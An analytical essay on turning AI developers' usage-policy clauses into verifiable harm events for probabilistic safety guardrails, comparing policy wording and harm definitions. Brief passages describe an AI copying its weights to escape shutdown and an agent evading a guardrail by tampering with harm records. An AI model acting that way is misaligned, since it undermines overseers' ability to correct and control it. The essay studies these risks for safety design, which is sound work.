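# Prohibited-use clauses in AI developers' usage policies as definitions of harm

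## What usage policies are, and why they might serve as definitions of harm

A usage policy is a binding document in which the developer of an AI model lists what people may not do with the model and what they may do only under certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish usage policies. Each policy consists of clauses, which are separately listed prohibitions or requirements. Some clauses are very short. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include the clauses "real money gambling" and "academic dishonesty", and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has one on content that "facilitates self-harm".

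Many developers call their usage policy an acceptable-use policy, a term that websites, employers, schools and libraries applied to the rules for their computers and networks long before generative AI. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) says one of the closest analogues is the rules for 3D printers at public libraries, some of which forbid patrons to print ghost guns, sex toys or swastikas. Like a language model, a 3D printer can make almost anything, so its owner has to restrict its output.

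These lists might also help define harm for AI safety systems. Some designs for safe AI include a predictor that estimates, before the system answers a question, how likely the answer is to lead to harm. If the probability is too high, the system refuses. The designer must first specify the harm event whose probability the predictor estimates, and this must be something that either happens or does not. Writing that specification from scratch is hard, and four large developers have already published long lists of what they do not want their models to be used for. However, they wrote the lists to govern users rather than to describe events.

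### How a policy binds users

A usage policy's legal form depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), the policy is part of the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are a contract between the company and the user that includes the usage policy, and users agree to it by accessing the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use the Claude app, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers, who may never have dealt with Anthropic.

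A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, so the developer needs a different way to restrict its use and includes the restrictions in the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, a person who accesses or uses the Llama 4 models agrees not to use them for the listed purposes and not to let others do so. Meta has little means of checking compliance, and tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless they publish the material or send it to Meta.

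The licence may also be legally weak. Klyman points out that such licences are copyright licences, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. Klyman also reports a legal argument that the first licensee has no duty to enforce the restrictions on the next one, and that the developer cannot sue that next licensee. Klyman nevertheless expects most companies to comply, because their lawyers dislike risk.

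For hosted models, the penalties are more practical. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow down, limit or close the account, if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may withdraw access, and users can appeal. Neither company has to show that anyone was harmed.

All four developers also allow exceptions, so the same use of the same model can break the rules for one person and not for another. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use for a particular partner, and Anthropic can write different restrictions into contracts with certain governmental customers. Google may exempt educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, as well as uses whose public benefits outweigh their harms. Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others who want to use Llama in a prohibited way to write in and ask for permission.

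### Model cards, behaviour rules and safety filters

Model cards, the descriptions that developers release alongside models, look similar to usage policies and often list "out-of-scope" uses. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so those uses do not have the same standing as prohibited ones. Some cards refer the reader back to the policy. For example, the Llama 4 model card, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists as out of scope any use that the usage policy and the licence prohibit.

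A usage policy sets rules for people, while a model behaviour policy sets out what the model itself should do. Developers enforce behaviour policies through training or through software that screens outputs. These policies tend to be broader than usage policies. Klyman observes that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate something rude.

A safety filter is software that blocks particular inputs or outputs as they pass through it. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its usage policy. For instance, the policy allows people to test the security of systems they own, but some of that work falls under Anthropic's real-time cyber safeguards. Testers can apply to have those safeguards adjusted.

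Some developers use their usage policies when training and testing models. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which says the company removed some policy-violating material from the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. When Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests, it counted a prompt as unsafe if it violated the usage policy. So at least one developer has already used its policy as a definition, though of unsafe prompts rather than of harm. A grader can read a whole prompt and compare it with the list of prohibited uses, but a predictor has to estimate harm that lies in the future and mostly outside the conversation.

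### The four developers' texts in late 2026

OpenAI published the current version of its usage policies on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. Most clauses are noun phrases under headings such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy", but the passages on minors, high-stakes automation and the use of OpenAI's outputs to train rival models are longer. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes several of the changes as clarifications. OpenAI also added approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that resell access to its models.

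OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021. In an October 2022 entry, the company reported that it had "moved to an outcomes-based approach", but it did not explain the phrase there. The June 2022 version had sorted applications into categories, so OpenAI probably meant that it would now look at what an application did instead of what type it was. The current text, however, is a list of uses, and many of its clauses mention no outcome.

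Anthropic revises its policy every year. It announced the latest version on 8 October 2026, with an effective date of 12 November. The document is much longer than OpenAI's and has three parts. The first lists fifteen groups of prohibitions that apply to everybody. The second sets requirements, such as review by a qualified person, for recommendations in fields like medicine and credit and for control of hazardous equipment. The third contains guidelines for chatbots, products for minors, agents (systems that act through tools and other software) and software in Anthropic's directories. Anthropic's stated purpose is to keep its products from being used to "create or contribute to real-world harm", which sounds close to what a predictor needs.

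According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of this year's changes are clarifications. For example, a new section on deceptive campaigns combines rules from four places in the policy. Anthropic added it after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this activity. Counting clauses is therefore a poor way to count harms, since an editor can split or merge clauses without changing what is banned.

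Google last modified its policy on 17 December 2024, almost two years before the OpenAI and Anthropic revisions. The policy is short, with twenty items under four headings, and applies to the Google products and services that refer to it. Most items concern "generating or distributing content", so it focuses more on what the model produces than the other three developers' policies do.

Meta's position is the most complicated, because it has different terms for different models. The Llama 4 policy, which has five headings, covers only that family, so it shouldn't be read as the company's general view of harm. On 15 October 2026 Meta released a newer open-weight model under a separate "Muse Model License" (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Its hosted models have another set of terms, first released on 8 July 2026 and updated on 5 August. According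 to ConductAtlas's comparison, both versions incorporate a separate document, the Meta Model API Acceptable Use Policy, and hold a business responsible for its own customers' compliance. The August version also makes users responsible for "Actions", meaning whatever the model's outputs cause or the system does on the user's behalf. Anthropic has a similar rule for people who build or deploy agents.

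### How far the policies agreed in 2024

Klyman's comparison of such policies is the fullest. It covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, 12 of whom had released the weights of their main model. Klyman read every policy line by line, listed each distinct prohibited use, and then checked every line again against the finished list. A line counted under a category only if its wording was nearly identical to the category's. This produced 127 categories and a grid showing which developers prohibited which uses.

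Misinformation or disinformation and harassment or abuse were the most common kinds of prohibited content, each in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Only seven policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Klyman takes the ranking of misinformation above child sexual abuse material as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. If so, a definition of harm based on these policies would partly reflect those risks. The length of a policy's list is also a poor guide to severity. Developers of open models listed more prohibited uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20), and one of Klyman's explanations is that developers have little reason not to add a ban they often cannot enforce.

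Agreement was low, at least among the developers with long lists. Klyman measured it with the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of the 127 categories that two developers either both prohibit or both leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 0.7 or less with at least half of the other developers. Anthropic prohibited 69 categories and Meta 44. Their score with each other was below 0.6, which implies that they had at most 31 prohibited categories in common and that at least 13 of Meta's 44 were missing from Anthropic's list.

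The measure counts a shared absence as a match, so developers with very short lists look alike. Klyman also required near-identical language, so two companies that prohibited the same thing in different words could be counted as disagreeing, and some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from differences in wording.

The coding also hides differences that matter for defining an event. Klyman recorded a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" simply as "spam", which makes sense in a survey of topics. But a model can generate spam within a single answer, while distributing it happens afterwards and needs a recipient. The label "misinformation" also covered different bans. Some developers banned misinformation outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models, banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm.

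Outside China, no authority was pushing developers to make their lists more alike. As Klyman describes the rules of the time, the EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies, but did not require them to prohibit any particular use. China's official guidance named 31 risks.

The figures are out of date, since all four developers have rewritten or replaced the texts that Klyman coded. In 2024 only four of the 30 policies prohibited content related to eating disorders, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were not among them. Both companies now prohibit promoting or facilitating eating disorders.

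### Breaking a rule and causing harm

Usage policies are an attractive starting point for defining harm because they are public and carry dates, and at least some developers revise them in response to misuse they have seen. The policies also cover far more kinds of misuse than most people would think of on their own.

Some clauses in these policies have little to do with harm as a safety designer would understand it, but they are easy to recognise and set aside. Anthropic prohibits paying with a stolen card and reselling access to Claude without permission. Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

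The clauses about serious dangers are harder to deal with, because breaking the rule and causing the harm don't always happen together. Suppose a clinic uses Claude to recommend treatments, a qualified doctor reviews each recommendation, and the patients know that AI was involved. The clinic has met Anthropic's requirements for medical advice, even if one of the treatments injures somebody.

Meta's own guidance on its clause about operating critical infrastructure gives an example of the reverse case. An electric company wants to use Llama to help manage the grid of the city of Burlington. Meta says the policy prohibits this, whether or not anything goes wrong. A predictor that estimated the chance of a blackout would allow this use if the model was likely to run the grid well, whereas one that estimated the chance of a policy violation would block it regardless.

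## What an outcome event must specify

Two papers co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, describe guardrails that use an estimated probability of harm, but both leave most of the definition of harm to others.

### Harm as a binary variable

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that runs each time an AI system is about to act. It estimates the probability that the action will violate a safety specification, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. The variable H is 1 if the violation happens and 0 if it doesn't. The check has to take place at run time because nobody can test a system on every possible query and output beforehand.

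In the simplest version, the guardrail starts from the current state of the world, s, and the action under consideration, a. It also needs a theory of how the world works, which gives a probability for each possible next state, s′, and a rule that gives the probability that s′ counts as harmful. For each next state the guardrail multiplies these two probabilities, and then it adds up the results:

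P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′)

In the Burlington electric company example, suppose an operator asks a model for the order in which to open and close circuits before a repair. With invented numbers, the theory gives a 95% chance of no outage, a 4% chance of a short one and a 1% chance of a long one. The rule assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 of counting as harm. The estimated probability of harm is therefore 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

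The 0.1 expresses doubt about whether "harm" includes a short power cut, not doubt about the grid, and the final figure mixes it with doubt about what the circuits will do. An outcome predicate is a statement about the later state of the world that an outside observer could find true or false without knowing anyone's purpose. If the rule for harm is an outcome predicate, every next state described in enough detail gets a 0 or a 1, and the only uncertainty left is about what will happen. Bengio and colleagues (2024) include this as the case in which harm is an observed part of the state. They also allow a language model to generate the rule, "perhaps unreliably".

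The paper's guardrail uses a cautious estimate of harm because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Averaging the predictions of all the theories that fit the data could miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. One version of the guardrail picks the theory for which plausibility multiplied by predicted harm is largest. Given enough independent data from an unchanging source, that theory's harm estimate will be at least as high as the true probability. Another version, for data whose source may change, takes the highest estimate among a set of credible theories. The chance that this estimate is at least as high as the true probability depends on how wide the set is.

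The group tried these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which a reward above a fixed limit made the game explode. Guardrails that used a very wide set of theories rejected almost every action. A guardrail that "cheated" by using the true theory still let the game explode often when the allowed risk was 10% per action, since a 10% risk taken 25 times compounds to about 93%. The game tests how well harm is estimated but not how it is defined, because an explosion is already a clear event. The paper lists turning safety rules written in ordinary language into a usable H as an open problem, and suggests spreading probability over several readings of an ambiguous rule.

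### Measuring the increase over silence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a predictor that only gives probabilities for statements about the world. Each statement must be true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." A claim that a particular person prefers red also qualifies, but "Red is the best color" does not. The designer picks one of these statements as H.

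The paper calls the choice of H a very difficult normative question and does not try to resolve it. It says that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It adds that H can be imperfect, because the choice affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is less reassuring for anyone who wants to turn a usage policy into H, since the guardrail determines which answers people get.

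Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability p of H both if the system gives the answer and if it abstains. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If giving the answer raises the log-odds of H by a set amount α or more compared with abstaining, the system withholds the answer.

The two papers therefore use different kinds of guardrail threshold. A guardrail threshold is the level of estimated harm at or above which a system withholds an answer. The 2024 paper uses an absolute threshold, which limits the probability of H itself. The 2026 paper uses a relative threshold, which limits how far the answer raises the log-odds of H above their level when the system abstains. If the Burlington operators would face a 2% risk of a long cut without the model and a 1% risk with it, an absolute threshold of 0.5% blocks the answer, but a relative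 threshold allows it.

A relative threshold makes sense only if not answering is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that it is, and say that settings where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. An operator who asks for help during a fault may be in such a setting. The paper also limits the risk of the whole deployment relative to a system that never answers, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. Its rule for single answers does not ensure that the deployment stays within this second limit, so a designer has to check that separately or assume it.

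The paper gives three examples of harmful events:

- The system takes actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to an outside server.
- The system causes economic, computational or political resources to concentrate in a single actor beyond a specified threshold.
- A mental-health chatbot, with the predictor as its guardrail, does severe mental-health harm to N users who were healthy at the start.

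All three would require many errors that fit together, and the safety argument depends on this. The paper's chatbot example has 100 users with 100 critical turns each, so the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem does not assume independence. But the argument gives little reassurance about a harm that one bad answer can cause, such as a single successful fraud.

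The guarantee also excludes harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. Excluding misuse leaves a serious gap here, because usage policies are mostly about what people do with models. A guardrail can still estimate how likely a user is to do damage with an answer, and the paper mentions misuse as a reason to have a guardrail. But the theorem does not guarantee that the guardrail will stop such a user. That depends on how accurate the estimate is and how well the designer chose H.

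### Worse than what?

Abstention is only one possible baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. The paper then compares the action with a default action that the analyst chooses, rather than with its absence. It measures harm as the expected loss of wellbeing relative to that default, counting only the cases in which the person ends up worse off.

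Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. But everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, while half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

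Now let H be "the patient dies". Both treatments lower its probability from 50% to 20%, so neither an absolute nor a relative threshold can distinguish them. The 2026 rule compares the overall risk with and without an answer, so the deaths an answer causes are offset by the deaths it prevents. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on what happens will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment.

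A designer could try to repair this by defining H as "the patient dies and would have lived without the treatment", but no observer can check that, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. An outcome predicate is therefore easier to verify than counterfactual harm, but misses some of it. I don't expect any wording to avoid this trade-off.

The choice of default matters just as much. If a bystander doesn't treat a dying patient, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander has failed to help but has done no harm. If a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 does nothing, the default is Treatment 1, so the same inaction is harmful. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the default and treat it as part of the question the analyst is asking.

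Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it leaves the person below that level and if taking it rather than some alternative caused the worse outcome. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

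The two groups disagree about hard cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's harm is zero, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is no treatment. They respond with a case in which an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have fired. The soldier would have died either way, yet the officer did harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because it allows the analyst to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire.

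These disagreements change how much harm a treatment is found to cause. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas the definition used by Richens and colleagues gives 0% and 10%. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern get 16% because they compare each treatment with the other as well as with doing nothing. After Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them.

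For a system that answers questions, the most practical baseline is probably what the person would have done without the answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this baseline for software that advises experts. The software can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone, and the user sets a ceiling on the average harm. Abstention works in much the same way as a baseline, with the added advantage that the system can actually abstain.

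### Six things to state

An outcome event must specify whom or what it affects so that a predictor can estimate it and an observer can check it. An event as vague as "somebody loses power" happens every day. Which group is harmed can also matter morally, not just how many people are. Beckers and colleagues point out that people feel very differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people at random than about one that harms 1,000 people from a single poor minority. A designer who shares that reaction needs a separate event for the minority.

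The event must also describe a change of state, or it may already be true before the system answers. The words "healthy at the start" do this in the chatbot example. The event must also specify how large the change has to be. "Severe" and "meaningfully" don't specify this, while "beyond a specified threshold" at least shows where a number should go.

None of the three examples has a time limit, so a predictor could not use them as they stand, though they are meant only as intuitive illustrations. Without a deadline, an observer can never conclude that the event did not happen, and over a long enough period a large power cut is close to certain whatever the model does. The 2024 formula has a built-in deadline because it covers only the next state. It excludes a harm that appears three months later unless the designer defines the next state as the state three months from now.

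The baseline can be part of either the event or the threshold. The examples about oversight and resources include some of it in the event by requiring that the system "has taken actions" or "caused" the result. An observer would then have to decide whether the system caused the result, and the accounts above disagree about causation. It is simpler to leave causes out of the event and use a relative threshold for the comparison, provided the designer says what abstention involves.

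Finally, the event needs a procedure for deciding whether it occurred, one that specifies which records count, who reads them and when. Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify the difficulty of distinguishing two theories, one on which H = 1 when harm has occurred and another on which H = 1 when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. If the records ever fail, the data will favour the theory about records. An agent could then get past the guardrail by tampering with the records instead of avoiding the harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the cautious set, so that the system can avoid tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

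A statement about a user's intentions fails this last requirement. Bengio and colleagues (2026) class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so a predictor can assign a probability to a statement about them, but no record will show whether the statement is true.

### A power cut, specified in full

For Burlington, a complete specification might look like this. The numbers are arbitrary choices for the sake of the example, not industry standards.

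| Part of the specification | Burlington power cut |
|---|---|
| Affected party | Customer accounts of the city's electric company |
| Change of state | From having power at the start of 1 March 2027 to having none |
| Size | At least 5,000 accounts at the same time, each without power for at least 60 minutes in a row |
| Time limit | The 60 minutes end no later than midnight at the close of 31 March 2027 |
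| Baseline | The model gives no answer and the operators plan the repair themselves |
| Settlement | An outside auditor reads the meter records on 30 April 2027; if any hour in March is missing for more than 1% of accounts, H counts as true |

Under this definition, a cut of a few minutes is no longer a borderline case, so its 0.1 becomes 0 and the estimate for the operator's question falls from 1.4% to 1%. The rule about missing records discourages tampering, because an agent that disabled the meters would cause H instead of hiding it. An accidental meter failure also counts as harm under this rule, which the designer may not be willing to accept.

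H can be true whatever the cause. If a storm brings down the lines, H is true even though the model had nothing to do with it. A forecast of storms raises the probability of H with or without the model's answer, so the weather largely cancels out under a relative threshold, but an absolute threshold could block every question about the grid for the whole month. Planned maintenance also counts unless the designer excludes cuts that the company announced, say, 48 hours ahead. An observer can check that exclusion as easily as the rest of the definition.

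Some real harms fall outside the event. H is false if 4,900 accounts lose power for a day, and also if a hospital loses power for 20 minutes and a patient dies. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover the hospital would make H true on many ordinary days, so it is better to write a second event for the hospital and let H be true if either occurs. The formal language of the 2026 paper allows such combinations.

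The table doesn't include the operator's reason for asking. An engineer planning a repair and a saboteur planning an attack could send the same question, and the predictor's output would differ only if the context made a long cut more likely in one case than in the other.

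## The parts of a clause and how the four developers word them

Unlike the power-cut specification, many usage policy clauses include the user's reason for asking or a condition such as lack of permission, and they apply even if nothing goes wrong. Criminal statutes also mix these elements, and lawyers have a standard method for separating them.

### Five parts

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, first published in 1962, is a draft criminal code that many US states borrowed from when they rewrote their own. Section 1.13, which appears in H2O's law casebook *Introduction to Element Analysis & Interpreting Statutes*, sorts the elements of an offence into three types. A conduct element is what a person does or fails to do. A circumstance element is a fact that holds at the time of the conduct. A result element is a consequence of the conduct. Under section 2.02, a conviction normally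 also requires a mental element: the person must have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently with respect to each material element. Material elements exclude matters such as which court may hear the case.

Hawaii also makes this division by statute, in *Hawaii Revised Statutes §702-205*. Leader-Elliott (2002), in *Commonwealth Criminal Code*, explains that Australia's federal code has the same three types, which it calls physical elements, and puts intention and knowledge among separate fault elements.

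Burglary, as usually defined today, consists of entering a building (conduct) without permission (circumstance) in order to commit a crime inside (mental element). Lawyers call it a conduct crime because it has no result element, so a burglar who finds the safe empty has still committed burglary. Murder is a result crime, so the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant's act caused someone's death.

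A designer who needs a harm event can use result elements most easily because they describe a later state of the world. A conduct element can also work if the conduct comes after the model's answer and leaves a trace, such as a login in a server's records. A mental element leaves no such trace, so a designer has to separate it from conduct, even though the Code counts a person's state of mind as part of their conduct.

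The Code is more helpful on exceptions, because it counts as an element any conduct, circumstance or result that rules out an excuse or justification. So if a clause forbids something and a later sentence exempts people who have permission, lack of permission is a circumstance element, just as if the clause itself had mentioned it.

Usage policies need a fifth part, the actor. The definition of burglary doesn't need to specify an actor because almost anybody can commit burglary. The Code says only that a "person" can be a human being or, where relevant, a company. By contrast, OpenAI bans national security uses for everyone except customers it has reviewed and approved. A company can break Meta's Llama 4 policy without running the model, by allowing somebody else to misuse it. Meta's terms for its hosted models, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, include a promise not to "knowingly enable"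 customers' violations, but the Llama 4 policy doesn't include the word "knowingly".

### Intrusion and malware in the four policies

All four policies cover breaking into computers and making malware, software written to damage, spy on or lock somebody's machine. The table marks the parts of each developer's main clauses on the subject.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
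| Actor | Anyone using the services | Anyone who submits inputs | Anyone using the AI in products under the policy | Anyone using the model or allowing others to |
| Conduct | Using the services "for" the listed things | Finding or exploiting flaws, gaining access, bypassing controls, creating malware and so on | Generating or distributing content | Creating malware, helping to create it, or doing "anything else" that could impair a system |
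| Circumstance | The system or property is "another's" | No authorisation, and no exception for research | The content "facilitates" malware or disruption | None in the clause itself |
| Result | Destruction, compromise or breach | Mostly none, though "gain" and "bypass" imply success | None | None has to occur, but impairment must be possible |
| Mental | "Malicious"; "for" may also imply a purpose | "Designed to", describing tools | None | None |

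Anthropic's section is the most detailed. Six of its eight items mention authorisation. The other two cover malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A closing exception allows legal security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. It also allows legal work within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The exception gives every item a circumstance element, including the two that don't mention authorisation.

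However, the exception applies only to "this section", and Anthropic mentions malware again in its section on fraud, alongside phishing. If a company hires a tester to send its own staff a fake phishing email, the security section allows the test, but the fraud section, read literally, forbids generating the email. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, as a human reviewer can work out, but a designer who copies the clauses into a harm event has to resolve the conflict manually.

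An earlier Anthropic policy more briefly prohibited violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of a computer system or network. That rule was closer to an outcome predicate, because an auditor can check whether a system became unavailable. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced a separate section on compromising computers and networks. The current list is much clearer about what users may not do, but it consists mostly of acts rather than outcomes.

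OpenAI's clause has the clearest result element of the four, since destruction, compromise and breach all happen to a system. But the word "for" leaves it unclear whether the clause covers someone who uses ChatGPT for a breach that never succeeds. Criminal codes usually have a general rule on attempts, whereas OpenAI's policy mentions attempts in three particular places, and the one in this clause concerns intellectual property. The clause also has no exception for permission, so a hired tester who breaks into a client's network has literally breached another's system.

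The conduct in Google's clause is generating or distributing content, so a user can violate it before anybody runs any code. "Facilitates" is a contribution verb: it forbids helping towards a harm whether or not the harm follows. Google's earlier policy, in March 2023, told users not to "perform or facilitate" dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Google announced the present wording in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which says that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. That may be true for users, since the heading still tells them not to compromise anyone's security. But the two versions are very different for a predictor, because performing an attack affects somebody's computer, whereas generating content happens inside the conversation.

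Meta's clause starts with creating malware and then widens to anything that could disable, overburden or interfere with a website or computer system, or impair its appearance. The word "could" means that none of these effects has to happen, and the clause doesn't say whose system it is. Read literally, it prohibits a shop owner from using Llama to write a load test for the shop's own website, because the test could overburden the site. Meta kept the clause word for word from its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* when it wrote the Llama 4 version.

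### Drafting habits across the whole policies

OpenAI's noun phrases often leave out the conduct. "Real money gambling" could mean placing bets, running a casino, writing software for one or advertising one. It is unclear whether "academic dishonesty" requires the user to hand in the work. The privacy clauses are more exact and contain most of the policy's circumstance elements. For instance, OpenAI forbids facial recognition databases only if the people in them have not consented, and real-time biometric identification only in public spaces.

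OpenAI is most precise about the use of its outputs to train rival models. That passage lists particular acts, such as supplying labels or filtering data, and prohibits them "even if you do not train the resulting model". This is a conduct clause, since a violation requires no result. OpenAI justifies it on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without the safeguards. The passage shows that OpenAI can specify exactly what completes a violation, which it hasn't done for gambling or intrusion.

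Anthropic writes long lists of verbs. Its clause on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons starts with "design, synthesize, produce, acquire, operate, test, deploy, or plan the deployment of". These verbs range from an early idea to an attack, so a predictor would have eight events to predict, with very different probabilities. For example, a user who asks about a design may be years from producing anything.

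Anthropic also often writes exceptions into its rules. It exempts clearly disclosed parody from its rule on impersonation, and medical or safety uses from its rule on emotion recognition. Some exceptions have limits. Where the law permits, an insurer can skip the usual human review of an AI recommendation if it pays the claim in full, but not if it pays a reduced amount. An auditor could check most of this from the insurer's files. The exceptions make the policy harder to read, but they often replace a vague judgement with a fact that somebody can look up.

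Anthropic introduces each of its lists of prohibitions with "This includes", and Google uses the same words, so the lists give examples of what the heading forbids rather than complete definitions. That is sensible in a contract, since nobody can foresee every kind of misuse. The definition of a harm event can't be open-ended in this way, because an observer has to be able to say that the event did not happen.

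Google puts 15 of its 20 items under the words "generating or distributing content that", sometimes with "facilitates" added. Klyman observes that usage policies restrict both the types of content that users may generate and the domains in which they may use a model. Google words both kinds of restriction as rules about content, which doesn't suit some items. One of them, read with its opening words, forbids content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, but the tracking would be done by a person or a piece of software, perhaps with the model's help, rather than by text or images. A designer would have to decide whether the event is tracking code appearing in an answer or a real person being tracked.

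Some form of "facilitate" applies to 13 of the 20 items in Google's policy. The policy rarely mentions the user's state of mind outside the misinformation heading, where four of the five items include the phrase "in order to deceive". Google's exceptions for educational, artistic and other uses come at the end and apply to all 20 items, so a designer would need to add them to each one.

Meta combines strings of verbs with headings that add elements of their own. The first heading, on violating the law or other people's rights, adds a circumstance. Its clause on illegal activity opens with eight verbs, from "engage in" to "further". The second heading adds a possible result, the risk of death or bodily harm, and the third adds a mental element by covering intentional deception. Two other items stand alone. One covers an omission, the failure to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system,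 and the other concerns third-party tools.

It is not clear whether the element in a heading also applies to the items under it. If it does, the shop owner's load test is allowed, because it breaks no law and violates nobody's rights. But in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta rules out the Burlington grid project without considering whether it would put anyone at risk of injury, so the heading seems to explain why the item is on the list, not to limit it. The same page defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". Either an intention or a result is enough under that definition, although the item's heading mentions only intentional deception.

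Meta still uses this format outside the Llama family. The *Meta Wearables Developer Acceptable Use Policy*, which Meta (2026) updated in September for its AI glasses, has the same first heading and the same promise not to "allow others to use" the platform for forbidden purposes. But Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released that model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of prohibited uses from which to draw a definition of harm.

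### Why clauses on one subject yield different events

These differences in wording change which cases a clause covers. The next table shows how the intrusion and malware clauses, read literally, apply to four invented cases, ignoring exceptions that a company might grant on request.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user has the model write working ransomware, then deletes it without running it | Unclear: no system suffers, but this may be "malicious" activity | Violation, unless it was authorised research | Violation, unless educational or similar | Violation |
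| Without permission, a user finds a flaw in a hospital's booking site, changes nothing and reports it | Probably no violation | Violation, unless the hospital has a disclosure policy that covers it | Probably no violation | Violation only if the search could have impaired the site |
| A hired tester breaks into a client's payroll system with written permission | Violation | No violation, if legal | Depends on whether the attack code counts as malware | Violation if the attack could have impaired the system |
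| An engineer asks for a routine update script, and a bug in it takes down the employer's website | No violation | No violation | Violation | Violation |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies give the same result only for the accident. A company is unlikely to close the engineer's account over a bad script, and the staff who enforce these policies surely read them more sensibly than this. A predictor could be allowed to do the same, but H would then be yet another event, namely that a sensible reviewer would call this a violation.

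The clauses also place the violation at different points between the request and the damage. Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts every file on a computer and deletes the backups. With invented numbers, there is a 95% chance that the answer contains working ransomware. If it does, there is a 10% chance that somebody runs it within a month on a computer whose owner has not agreed. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that the owner permanently loses data. Ignoring other ways in which these things could come about, the probabilities are:

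- Working ransomware appears in the answer: 95%.
- Somebody runs it without the owner's permission: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%.
- The owner permanently loses data: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 3.8%.

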